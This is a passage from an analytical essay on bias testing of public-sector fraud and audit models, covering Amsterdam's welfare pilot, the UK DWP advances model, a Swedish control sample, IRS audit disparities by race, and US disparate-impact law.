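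After the reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western nationals. But the gap in hit rates between the two groups widened, as one would expect when their underlying rates differ. The city had corrected only for nationality, and full-time parents, whom the model had already wrongly flagged more often than other applicants, fared even worse by comparison.

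Amsterdam then let the model screen all incoming applications for about three months in 2023. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, the register from April to July.) This time, the model wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations than the caseworkers' own screening had, but each investigation was about as likely to find something.

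The model led to extra investigations because half the files it was trained on were suspicious, so it flagged too many people when few applications were. The city could have corrected this by raising the threshold. The reversal by nationality is harder to explain. Some of it may be chance, since three months of applications yield modest numbers for each group.

Amsterdam could not tell whether its caseworkers would have done better in those months, because the model had replaced them entirely. If it had randomly assigned half the applications to the model and half to caseworkers, it would have kept the comparison the law requires. In late November 2023 it announced it would shelve the project.

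Even a successful pilot would not have shown whether the model discriminated by ethnic origin. The city tested by nationality, so it counted a Dutch citizen with Turkish parents as Dutch. Most of the recipients with ties to Turkey in the Almelo case had Dutch nationality. A model could treat the two nationality groups equally and still select Dutch citizens of foreign descent far more often than other Dutch citizens.

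### What the British department tested

People who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance before their first payment. DWP uses a model to estimate the probability that a request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who approves or declines them. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official transparency record from December 2025, describes a process in which the employee sees no score and doesn't know that the request came from the model. Staff also receive control cases, which makes it harder for them to assume that every file is suspect. This is a better safeguard than most systems have. DWP withholds nearly everything else about the model, including its training data and how many requests it refers.

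Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* criticised DWP for mentioning a fairness analysis in its annual report without publishing the results. The charity obtained an 11-page version from February 2024 through a freedom of information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis found statistically significant disparities for every characteristic it covered: age, disability, marital status and nationality. It did not cover race, sex, sexual orientation or religion. DWP blacked out which age groups and nationalities the model referred more often, saying that disclosure could help people game the system.

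Officials nevertheless had "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment", even about the characteristics they had not analysed, because a human makes every decision. The Court of Appeal had rejected much the same argument from the police in *Bridges*.

Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee then criticised DWP for not doing enough to understand the impact of machine learning, and that DWP promised to publish its analyses. The first analysis appeared in July 2025. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025 and compares each group with the largest group in its category. In the first column of numbers, a figure of 2 means that the model referred the group's requests twice as often as the largest group's. In the second, it means that staff refused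 twice as large a share of the referred requests.

| Group | Compared with | Referral ratio | Refusal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
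| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

People aged 66 and over can claim only in unusual circumstances and made up 0.1 per cent of the data, so DWP rightly advises caution about the ratio of 49 between their referral rate and that of people aged 35 to 44. DWP withholds the younger group's rate, but since no group's rate can exceed 100 per cent, the ratio implies that the model referred at most about 2 per cent of the younger group's requests.

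DWP measured only age as a protected characteristic. For the others it relies on an optional questionnaire, and fewer than 70 per cent of the claimants the model rated high-risk had given usable answers. That is a good reason to distrust the answers, but sex and ethnicity remain untested.

The assessment also states that nationality "is not a protected characteristic". This is misleading, because the Equality Act defines race to include nationality. A claimant could therefore use the ratio of 2.27 as evidence of indirect race discrimination, and DWP would have to justify it.

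### Why officials accepted the disparities

DWP considers an outcome good if the two ratios in the table point the same way, meaning that a group the model refers more often should also have a larger share of its referred requests refused. By this standard, the results were good for younger claimants, couples and people with an illness, but not for claimants over 45 or non-UK nationals. DWP said it would retrain the model.

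The standard is a variant of the hit-rate test and has some odd results. DWP approves of the figures for couples because both ratios are below 1. But if staff refused 40 per cent of the referred requests from single claimants, for example, they refused fewer than 10 per cent of those from couples. The model would then have referred couples almost as often as single people, although it was wrong about more than nine in ten of the couples it referred. A member of a couple would be 1.25 times as likely as a single claimant to be referred without cause. If the refusal rate for single claimants were below about 21 per cent, couples would be less likely than single claimants to be referred without cause. DWP published only ratios, so outsiders cannot work out which group was more likely to be referred without cause.

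For non-UK nationals, the standard errs in the other direction. DWP treats nearly equal refusal rates as a warning sign, although an authority would want to show such rates to justify unequal selection. They do not remove the disparity in selection, and a hit rate can mislead about the threshold, but they are the best evidence DWP has on this point.

Officials also argue that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so an impostor's request may be counted in the wrong group. That is plausible, but DWP could correct for much of it. Staff eventually approve the genuine requests, so DWP could calculate what share of each group's approved requests the model had referred. Unlike the published ratios, this share would measure the burden on honest claimants.

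The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, looked into the model because of concerns about nationality. It closed the case in August 2026 after DWP had shown it classified information. The IMA reported in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that nationality, "or similar", is not a risk factor in the model. That largely answers a claim of direct discrimination, but it does not support the IMA's further conclusion that EU citizens face no increased risk of disadvantage, because the model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often even though it did not use their nationality.

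### Savings, burdens and the test of a new model

DWP says the model is about three times as effective as a random control group. The annex describes this group as samples of low-risk and high-risk requests combined "in equal proportions". If half the group had been high-risk, the model could have looked at most twice as effective, because staff would refuse the high-risk half at the same rate as the model's other referrals. The reported figure of 2.9 is therefore possible only if DWP sampled the same fraction of each kind, which makes the group representative of all requests. On that reading, the figure is good evidence of suitability.

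The evidence on proportionality is weaker. DWP's most senior official, Schofield (2025), told the committee in a letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then refused. He put fraud on advances at between £0 and £60 million in 2024–25 alone, and wrote that DWP has no formal random enquiry programme to measure it. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told the news site PublicTechnology that the small gains raised questions about whether the tool was proportionate, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

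The burden may also be small, since claimants whose requests staff approved after a referral waited a median of one day longer than others. But the median does not show how long the slowest cases took, and it excludes genuine claimants whom staff refused by mistake. Those cases matter most because people ask for an advance when they need money at once.

By October 2025, DWP had deployed only one machine-learning model, the advances model, and had four more in development and testing, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that internal analyses of several pilot models also found disparities.

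In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and at what rates by protected characteristic. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no rates. It stated that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That statement is consistent with the advances model only because the model sends requests to a decision-maker rather than a fraud investigator. The difference in selection is the same for the person concerned, whichever official receives the request.

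*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, November 2026) reported that DWP was testing a model to choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether a claimant receives the correct amount. DWP again said that staff would make all the decisions. Reviewers found that 20 per cent of the claims they checked in 2024–25 were incorrect, but this is not an estimate of the error rate across all claims, because the reviews concentrate on claims that DWP already considers at risk. During the test, DWP could choose some reviews with the model, some by its existing method and some at random. It would then know how each method affects each group before it has to defend using one of them.

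### The Swedish control sample

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a model to select parental-benefit claims for checks. In November 2024, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported that the model disproportionately targeted marginalised groups. They had compared the people it selected with a random control sample.

Such a sample is useful even without data on all claimants. In the invented benefits authority, 1,000 people drawn at random would include about 200 members of group A, or 20 per cent. Among the 5,000 people whom the profile selected, the share is 36 per cent. Group A's share of the selected people is 1.8 times its share of the sample, and group B's is 0.8 times. Dividing 1.8 by 0.8 gives 2.25, the true selection ratio. The researchers need to know the origin of 6,000 people instead of 100,000. By chance, the sample could include anywhere from about 175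 to 225 members of group A, which would put the estimated ratio between 2.7 and 1.9, still clearly a disparity.

A control sample can also test the usual defence that a group faces more checks because it breaks the rules more often. Amsterdam's pilot could not test this because it had no random checks. DWP's published ratios cannot test it either, but DWP could do so by breaking down its control group's results by age and nationality.

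This second use needs a larger sample. Suppose 8 per cent of group A and 5.5 per cent of group B break the rule. Among 200 randomly chosen members of group A, investigators would find about 16 breaches, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 5 and 12.6 per cent, so the authority could not conclude that group A breaks the rule more often than group B. Even with nearly 2,800 random checks, the difference would be only about two standard errors. A sample large enough to raise a presumption of discrimination can therefore be too small for the authority to rebut it.

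## United States law and the tax audits of Black taxpayers

Researchers in the United States could use nearly 72,000 random checks to find out why the tax agency audited Black taxpayers more often than others. Black taxpayers have weaker legal protection there than they would in Europe, even though Britain modelled its first ban on indirect discrimination on a United States employment case.

### Griggs and the two numerical guides

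Duke Power, an electricity company, had kept Black workers at one North Carolina plant in the labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. To work in the other departments, people needed a high-school diploma and, from the day the Civil Rights Act took effect in 1965, satisfactory scores on two general aptitude tests. In the 1960 census, 34 per cent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of Black men. White employees without diplomas who were hired before these rules did their jobs well.

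In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Act, which covers employment, forbids a neutral requirement that excludes Black workers and is unrelated to job performance, whatever the employer intended. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, outlines the order of proof that developed from this ruling. Workers must show that a particular practice causes a significant disparity, and the employer must then show that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. If it does, the workers can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Under European law, the defendant must prove that no such alternative exists.

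Two numerical guides help to decide whether a disparity is large enough. Under the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted for hiring in 1978, a group's selection rate is evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate:

lower rate / higher rate < 0.8

The other guide is the gap divided by its standard error, which United States courts express as a number of standard deviations. With selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ in groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, and an overall rate of *p*, the number of standard deviations is

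*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the Supreme Court wrote that social scientists would doubt that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations arose by chance. Mexican-Americans made up 79 per cent of the population in the Texas county concerned but only 339 of the 870 people summoned for grand juries, a gap of about 29 standard deviations.

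The two guides can disagree in both directions, as these invented employers show:

| | White applicants hired | Black applicants hired | Ratio | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| Large firm | 2,500 of 5,000 (50%) | 2,300 of 5,000 (46%) | 0.92 | 4.0 |

The small firm fails the four-fifths rule, but its gap could easily be due to chance. The large firm passes, even though its gap is almost certainly not due to chance. Courts may consider both the ratio of selection rates and the statistical significance of the gap, but neither is decisive alone.

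### Public programmes and the Sandoval ruling

Title VI of the same Act prohibits only intentional discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, such as state welfare offices, schools and local police. Federal departments went further in their regulations. The Justice Department's, adopted in 1966, barred funded bodies from using criteria or methods that had a discriminatory effect. A state welfare agency whose fraud profile selected Black recipients more often without good reason could therefore have lost its federal funding.

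In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that individuals could not sue to enforce these rules. Martha Sandoval had sued because Alabama offered its driving-licence test only in English, which she argued discriminated by national origin. The majority assumed that the rules were valid but held that private plaintiffs can sue only over intentional discrimination. People affected by a neutral profile could still complain to the federal department that funded it, but they depended on that department to act.

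Title VI does not help people whom the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, selects for audit. In *Soberal-Perez v. Heckler* (1983), a case about Social Security notices, a federal appeals court held that the statute does not cover benefits the federal government administers itself. The Constitution's equal-protection guarantee binds the IRS, but since *Washington v. Davis* (1976) claimants have had to prove discriminatory intent.

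### Estimating race from names and addresses

The IRS does not record taxpayers' race. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated it from each taxpayer's first name, surname and census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 people. They did this for about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the agency had audited some 780,000.

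The method combines the three clues with Bayes' rule. Suppose a first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, a surname is twice as common, and Black people are four times as likely as others to live in a certain block group. If 12 per cent of the population is Black, the odds start at 12 to 88. Multiplying them by 3 × 2 × 4 gives odds of 288 to 88, or a probability of about 77 per cent, that a person with all three features is Black.

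This calculation assumes that, within each racial group, names and neighbourhoods are unrelated, which is not quite true. The researchers therefore checked the estimates against the race that about 2.5 million taxpayers had reported when registering to vote in North Carolina. The estimates were reasonably accurate, though somewhat too low among lower-income people who claimed a tax credit.

Even accurate probabilities do not show which individuals are Black, so the team calculated the disparity in two ways. In a hypothetical example, two equally large sets of taxpayers are 20 per cent and 80 per cent Black. In the first, the IRS audits 2 per cent of Black taxpayers and 1 per cent of others. In the second, where incomes are lower, it audits 2.3 and 1.3 per cent. The true gap across both sets is 1.18 percentage points, but researchers can see only the overall audit rates, which are 1.2 per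 cent in the first set and 2.1 per cent in the second.

One method counts each person in the first set as 20 per cent Black and each person in the second as 80 per cent Black. It gives a gap of 0.54 percentage points, which is too small because it mixes the groups. The other method fits a straight line. The audit rate rises by 0.9 points as the probability of being Black rises from 20 to 80 per cent, so the line implies a gap of 1.5 points between 0 and 100 per cent. This estimate is too large because it attributes the effect of low incomes in the second set to race.

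The true gap lies between the two results if Black taxpayers are audited more often than others with the same estimated probability of being Black, and if, among people of the same race, those whose names and addresses suggest that they are Black are audited more often than the rest. Both conditions held in the North Carolina data. Bounding the gap in this way is a substantial improvement on a single estimate from names.

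### The gap among tax-credit claimants

The IRS audited Black taxpayers at an estimated 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The lower estimate corresponds to audit rates of 1.24 per cent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 per cent for others.

Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the earned income tax credit, a payment to workers on low and middle incomes that can exceed the tax they owe. The IRS audited these claimants more than four times as often as other taxpayers, and Black taxpayers were more likely to claim the credit. But their higher claim rate explained only about a fifth of the gap in the researchers' preferred calculation. Differences in audit rates between Black and other claimants explained 70 to 73 per cent, although other ways of dividing the gap put that share anywhere from 32 to 83 per cent. By the lower estimate, the IRS audited 3.00 per cent of Black claimants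 and 1.04 per cent of others.

The IRS usually audits claimants by post, and about two-thirds of these audits take place before it pays the refund. People who do not reply generally lose the credit. The burden also falls mainly on people with little money. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) found that audits about eligibility for the credit accounted for at least about half of the spike in audit rates at the lowest incomes.

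Differences in how much tax people underpaid do not explain the disparity. Elzayn and colleagues used the IRS's random audits from 2010 to 2014 to estimate underpayment among people the agency had not selected. At every level of underpayment, it had audited Black claimants more often than others. The team then simulated other ways of selecting the same share of claimants, about 1.45 per cent. Two of them assume that the agency already knows the result of every audit, and two rely on a prediction:

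| Claimants selected by | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Total underpaid tax, known | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Total underpaid tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Overclaimed credits, known | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |

The IRS's main selection program, the Dependent Database, looks for wrongly claimed credits, which often involve children. To claim a child, a taxpayer must be related to the child and live with them for more than half the year. Black claimants broke such rules more often, possibly because fewer of them are married and the rules prevent people from claiming an unmarried partner's child. The largest underpayments came mostly from people who hid business income, who were disproportionately not Black.

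Prediction errors also widened the gap. Birth records, which the IRS uses to check family relationships, lacked the father's name for 53.6 per cent of the children claimed by Black taxpayers and 36.9 per cent of those claimed by other taxpayers. This made it harder for the system to verify the claims of Black fathers who were entitled to the credit.

By the European test, predicting total underpayment looks like a strong alternative to the IRS's method, since it finds more unpaid tax and reduces the burden on Black claimants. But it would select other claimants almost four times as often as Black claimants, reversing the disparity instead of removing it. It would also be expensive. An audit of a claimant with substantial business income cost about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues calculated that the extra tax found would more than cover the cost, but the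 agency would probably have to do fewer audits at first.

### Predicting any error or its size

An agency can rank people by how much they probably underpaid, or by how likely they are to have made any error. The second approach prioritises auditing small, common mistakes over large, rare ones. In an earlier version of the study, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) listed this approach among the policies that tended to raise the audit rate of Black taxpayers.

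The later version qualifies this. The researchers trained models to predict whether an audit would find an error of at least $100. When these models looked for underpaid tax of any kind, they selected more Black claimants than models that predicted the amount. When they looked only for overclaimed credits, as the IRS mainly did, they produced a smaller disparity. Predicting whether there was an error, rather than its size, therefore does not explain the actual gap, and the agency's focus on overclaimed credits mattered more.

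The way the IRS counted errors could still have distorted its choice of whom to audit. According to *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, the IRS tries to keep down its "no-change rate", the share of audits that bring in no extra revenue. It counted audits of people who never replied as successful, and its own research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. If the IRS plans new audits from those results, it could target people who do not answer letters, whether or not they broke a rule. GAO also found that some risk scores varied by sex and dated from 2001.

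### What the tax agency did

In May 2023 IRS commissioner Werfel wrote to the Senate that the agency did not consider race when selecting returns, but promised to address "any disparate impact" of its actions. The IRS then cut new audits of credit claimants from 183,607 in fiscal year 2023 to 86,521 in 2024. It also introduced a new scoring model and planned two trials of machine-learning models, one of which targeted business expenses, in line with the study's findings.

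*The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), found that the IRS had no results yet and had set no measurable goal for reducing the racial disparity. IRS officials said that people with similar levels of non-compliance should face similar audit risks, but the inspectors could not tell how the officials would measure this. The random audits offer one way, since Elzayn and colleagues used them to make this comparison. The IRS agreed to monitor each year the demographics of the taxpayers it selects for audit.

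Halving the number of audits spares many people the burden, but it does not show that the agency now selects taxpayers more equally. The same is true of the drop in audits after later staff cuts. According to the Reuters report *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*, the agency opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in 2024.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

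On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. On 10 December, the Department of Justice (2025) removed the effect-based provisions from its Title VI regulations. The Transportation Department did the same in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department followed in July, according to Ma's *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a similar rule at the health department.

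The Justice Department's main argument is that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination, so a regulation cannot prohibit more. *Sandoval* gives this considerable support, because the majority saw a tension between the regulations and the statute, although it did not strike down the regulations. The Department also argues that the rules push funded bodies to avoid unequal results by treating racial groups differently, which the Constitution forbids. It adds that the rules cause confusion and cost money, and that little will change in practice because its own enforcement since *Sandoval* has been "minimal and sporadic".

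Supporters of the old rules reply that looking at effects can expose hidden discrimination and needless barriers. The Department answers that unequal outcomes can still serve as evidence of intent, which addresses hidden discrimination but not needless barriers. In *Griggs*, the lower courts had found no racial purpose behind the diploma rule, so the workers would have lost if they had needed to prove discriminatory intent.

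The tax study also weakens the argument about racial balancing, because changing which errors the IRS looks for would alter the disparity without using anyone's race to select taxpayers. The constitutional objection would be stronger if officials adjusted the target until the racial shares were equal.

The Department issued its rule without inviting public comment, relying on an exception for matters such as grants, which is an obvious point for opponents to challenge. Its position is also not entirely consistent, because, as the law firm Pillsbury noted, the Attorney General had advised funded bodies in July 2025 to evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria.

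### What an audit can still be used for

Employees can still sue over disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. Knappenberger reports that the office would require employers to show only that a practice is rational or helpful, and workers to identify an equally effective alternative. The opinion guides the executive branch but does not bind the courts.

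For public programmes, an audit can support a claim of intentional discrimination. In *Castaneda*, the size of the gap helped shift the burden of proof to the state, but officials in that case had wide discretion over whom to summon. An authority with a fixed scoring formula can point to the formula as a neutral explanation. Continuing to use the formula after an audit has revealed a disparity does not by itself prove intent, since the Supreme Court held in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) that officials must have acted because of the harm to a group, not merely despite it. An audit is therefore much more useful alongside evidence of how officials chose the criteria, such as a memo proposing a district because of its residents' race.

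State law can offer more protection than federal law. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 bars state and local authorities from using criteria that have a racially discriminatory effect, and it lets the people harmed sue. A selection ratio could therefore be about as strong evidence against an Illinois welfare office as it is in Europe.

A state law of this kind does not apply to the IRS, but federal law requires the agency to evaluate its employees on whether they treat taxpayers fairly and equitably. TIGTA considers racial disparities in audit selection incompatible with that standard. Inspectors can use this requirement to press for changes, as they did in 2025, but it is unlikely to help a taxpayer get an audit annulled in court because it concerns staff evaluations.
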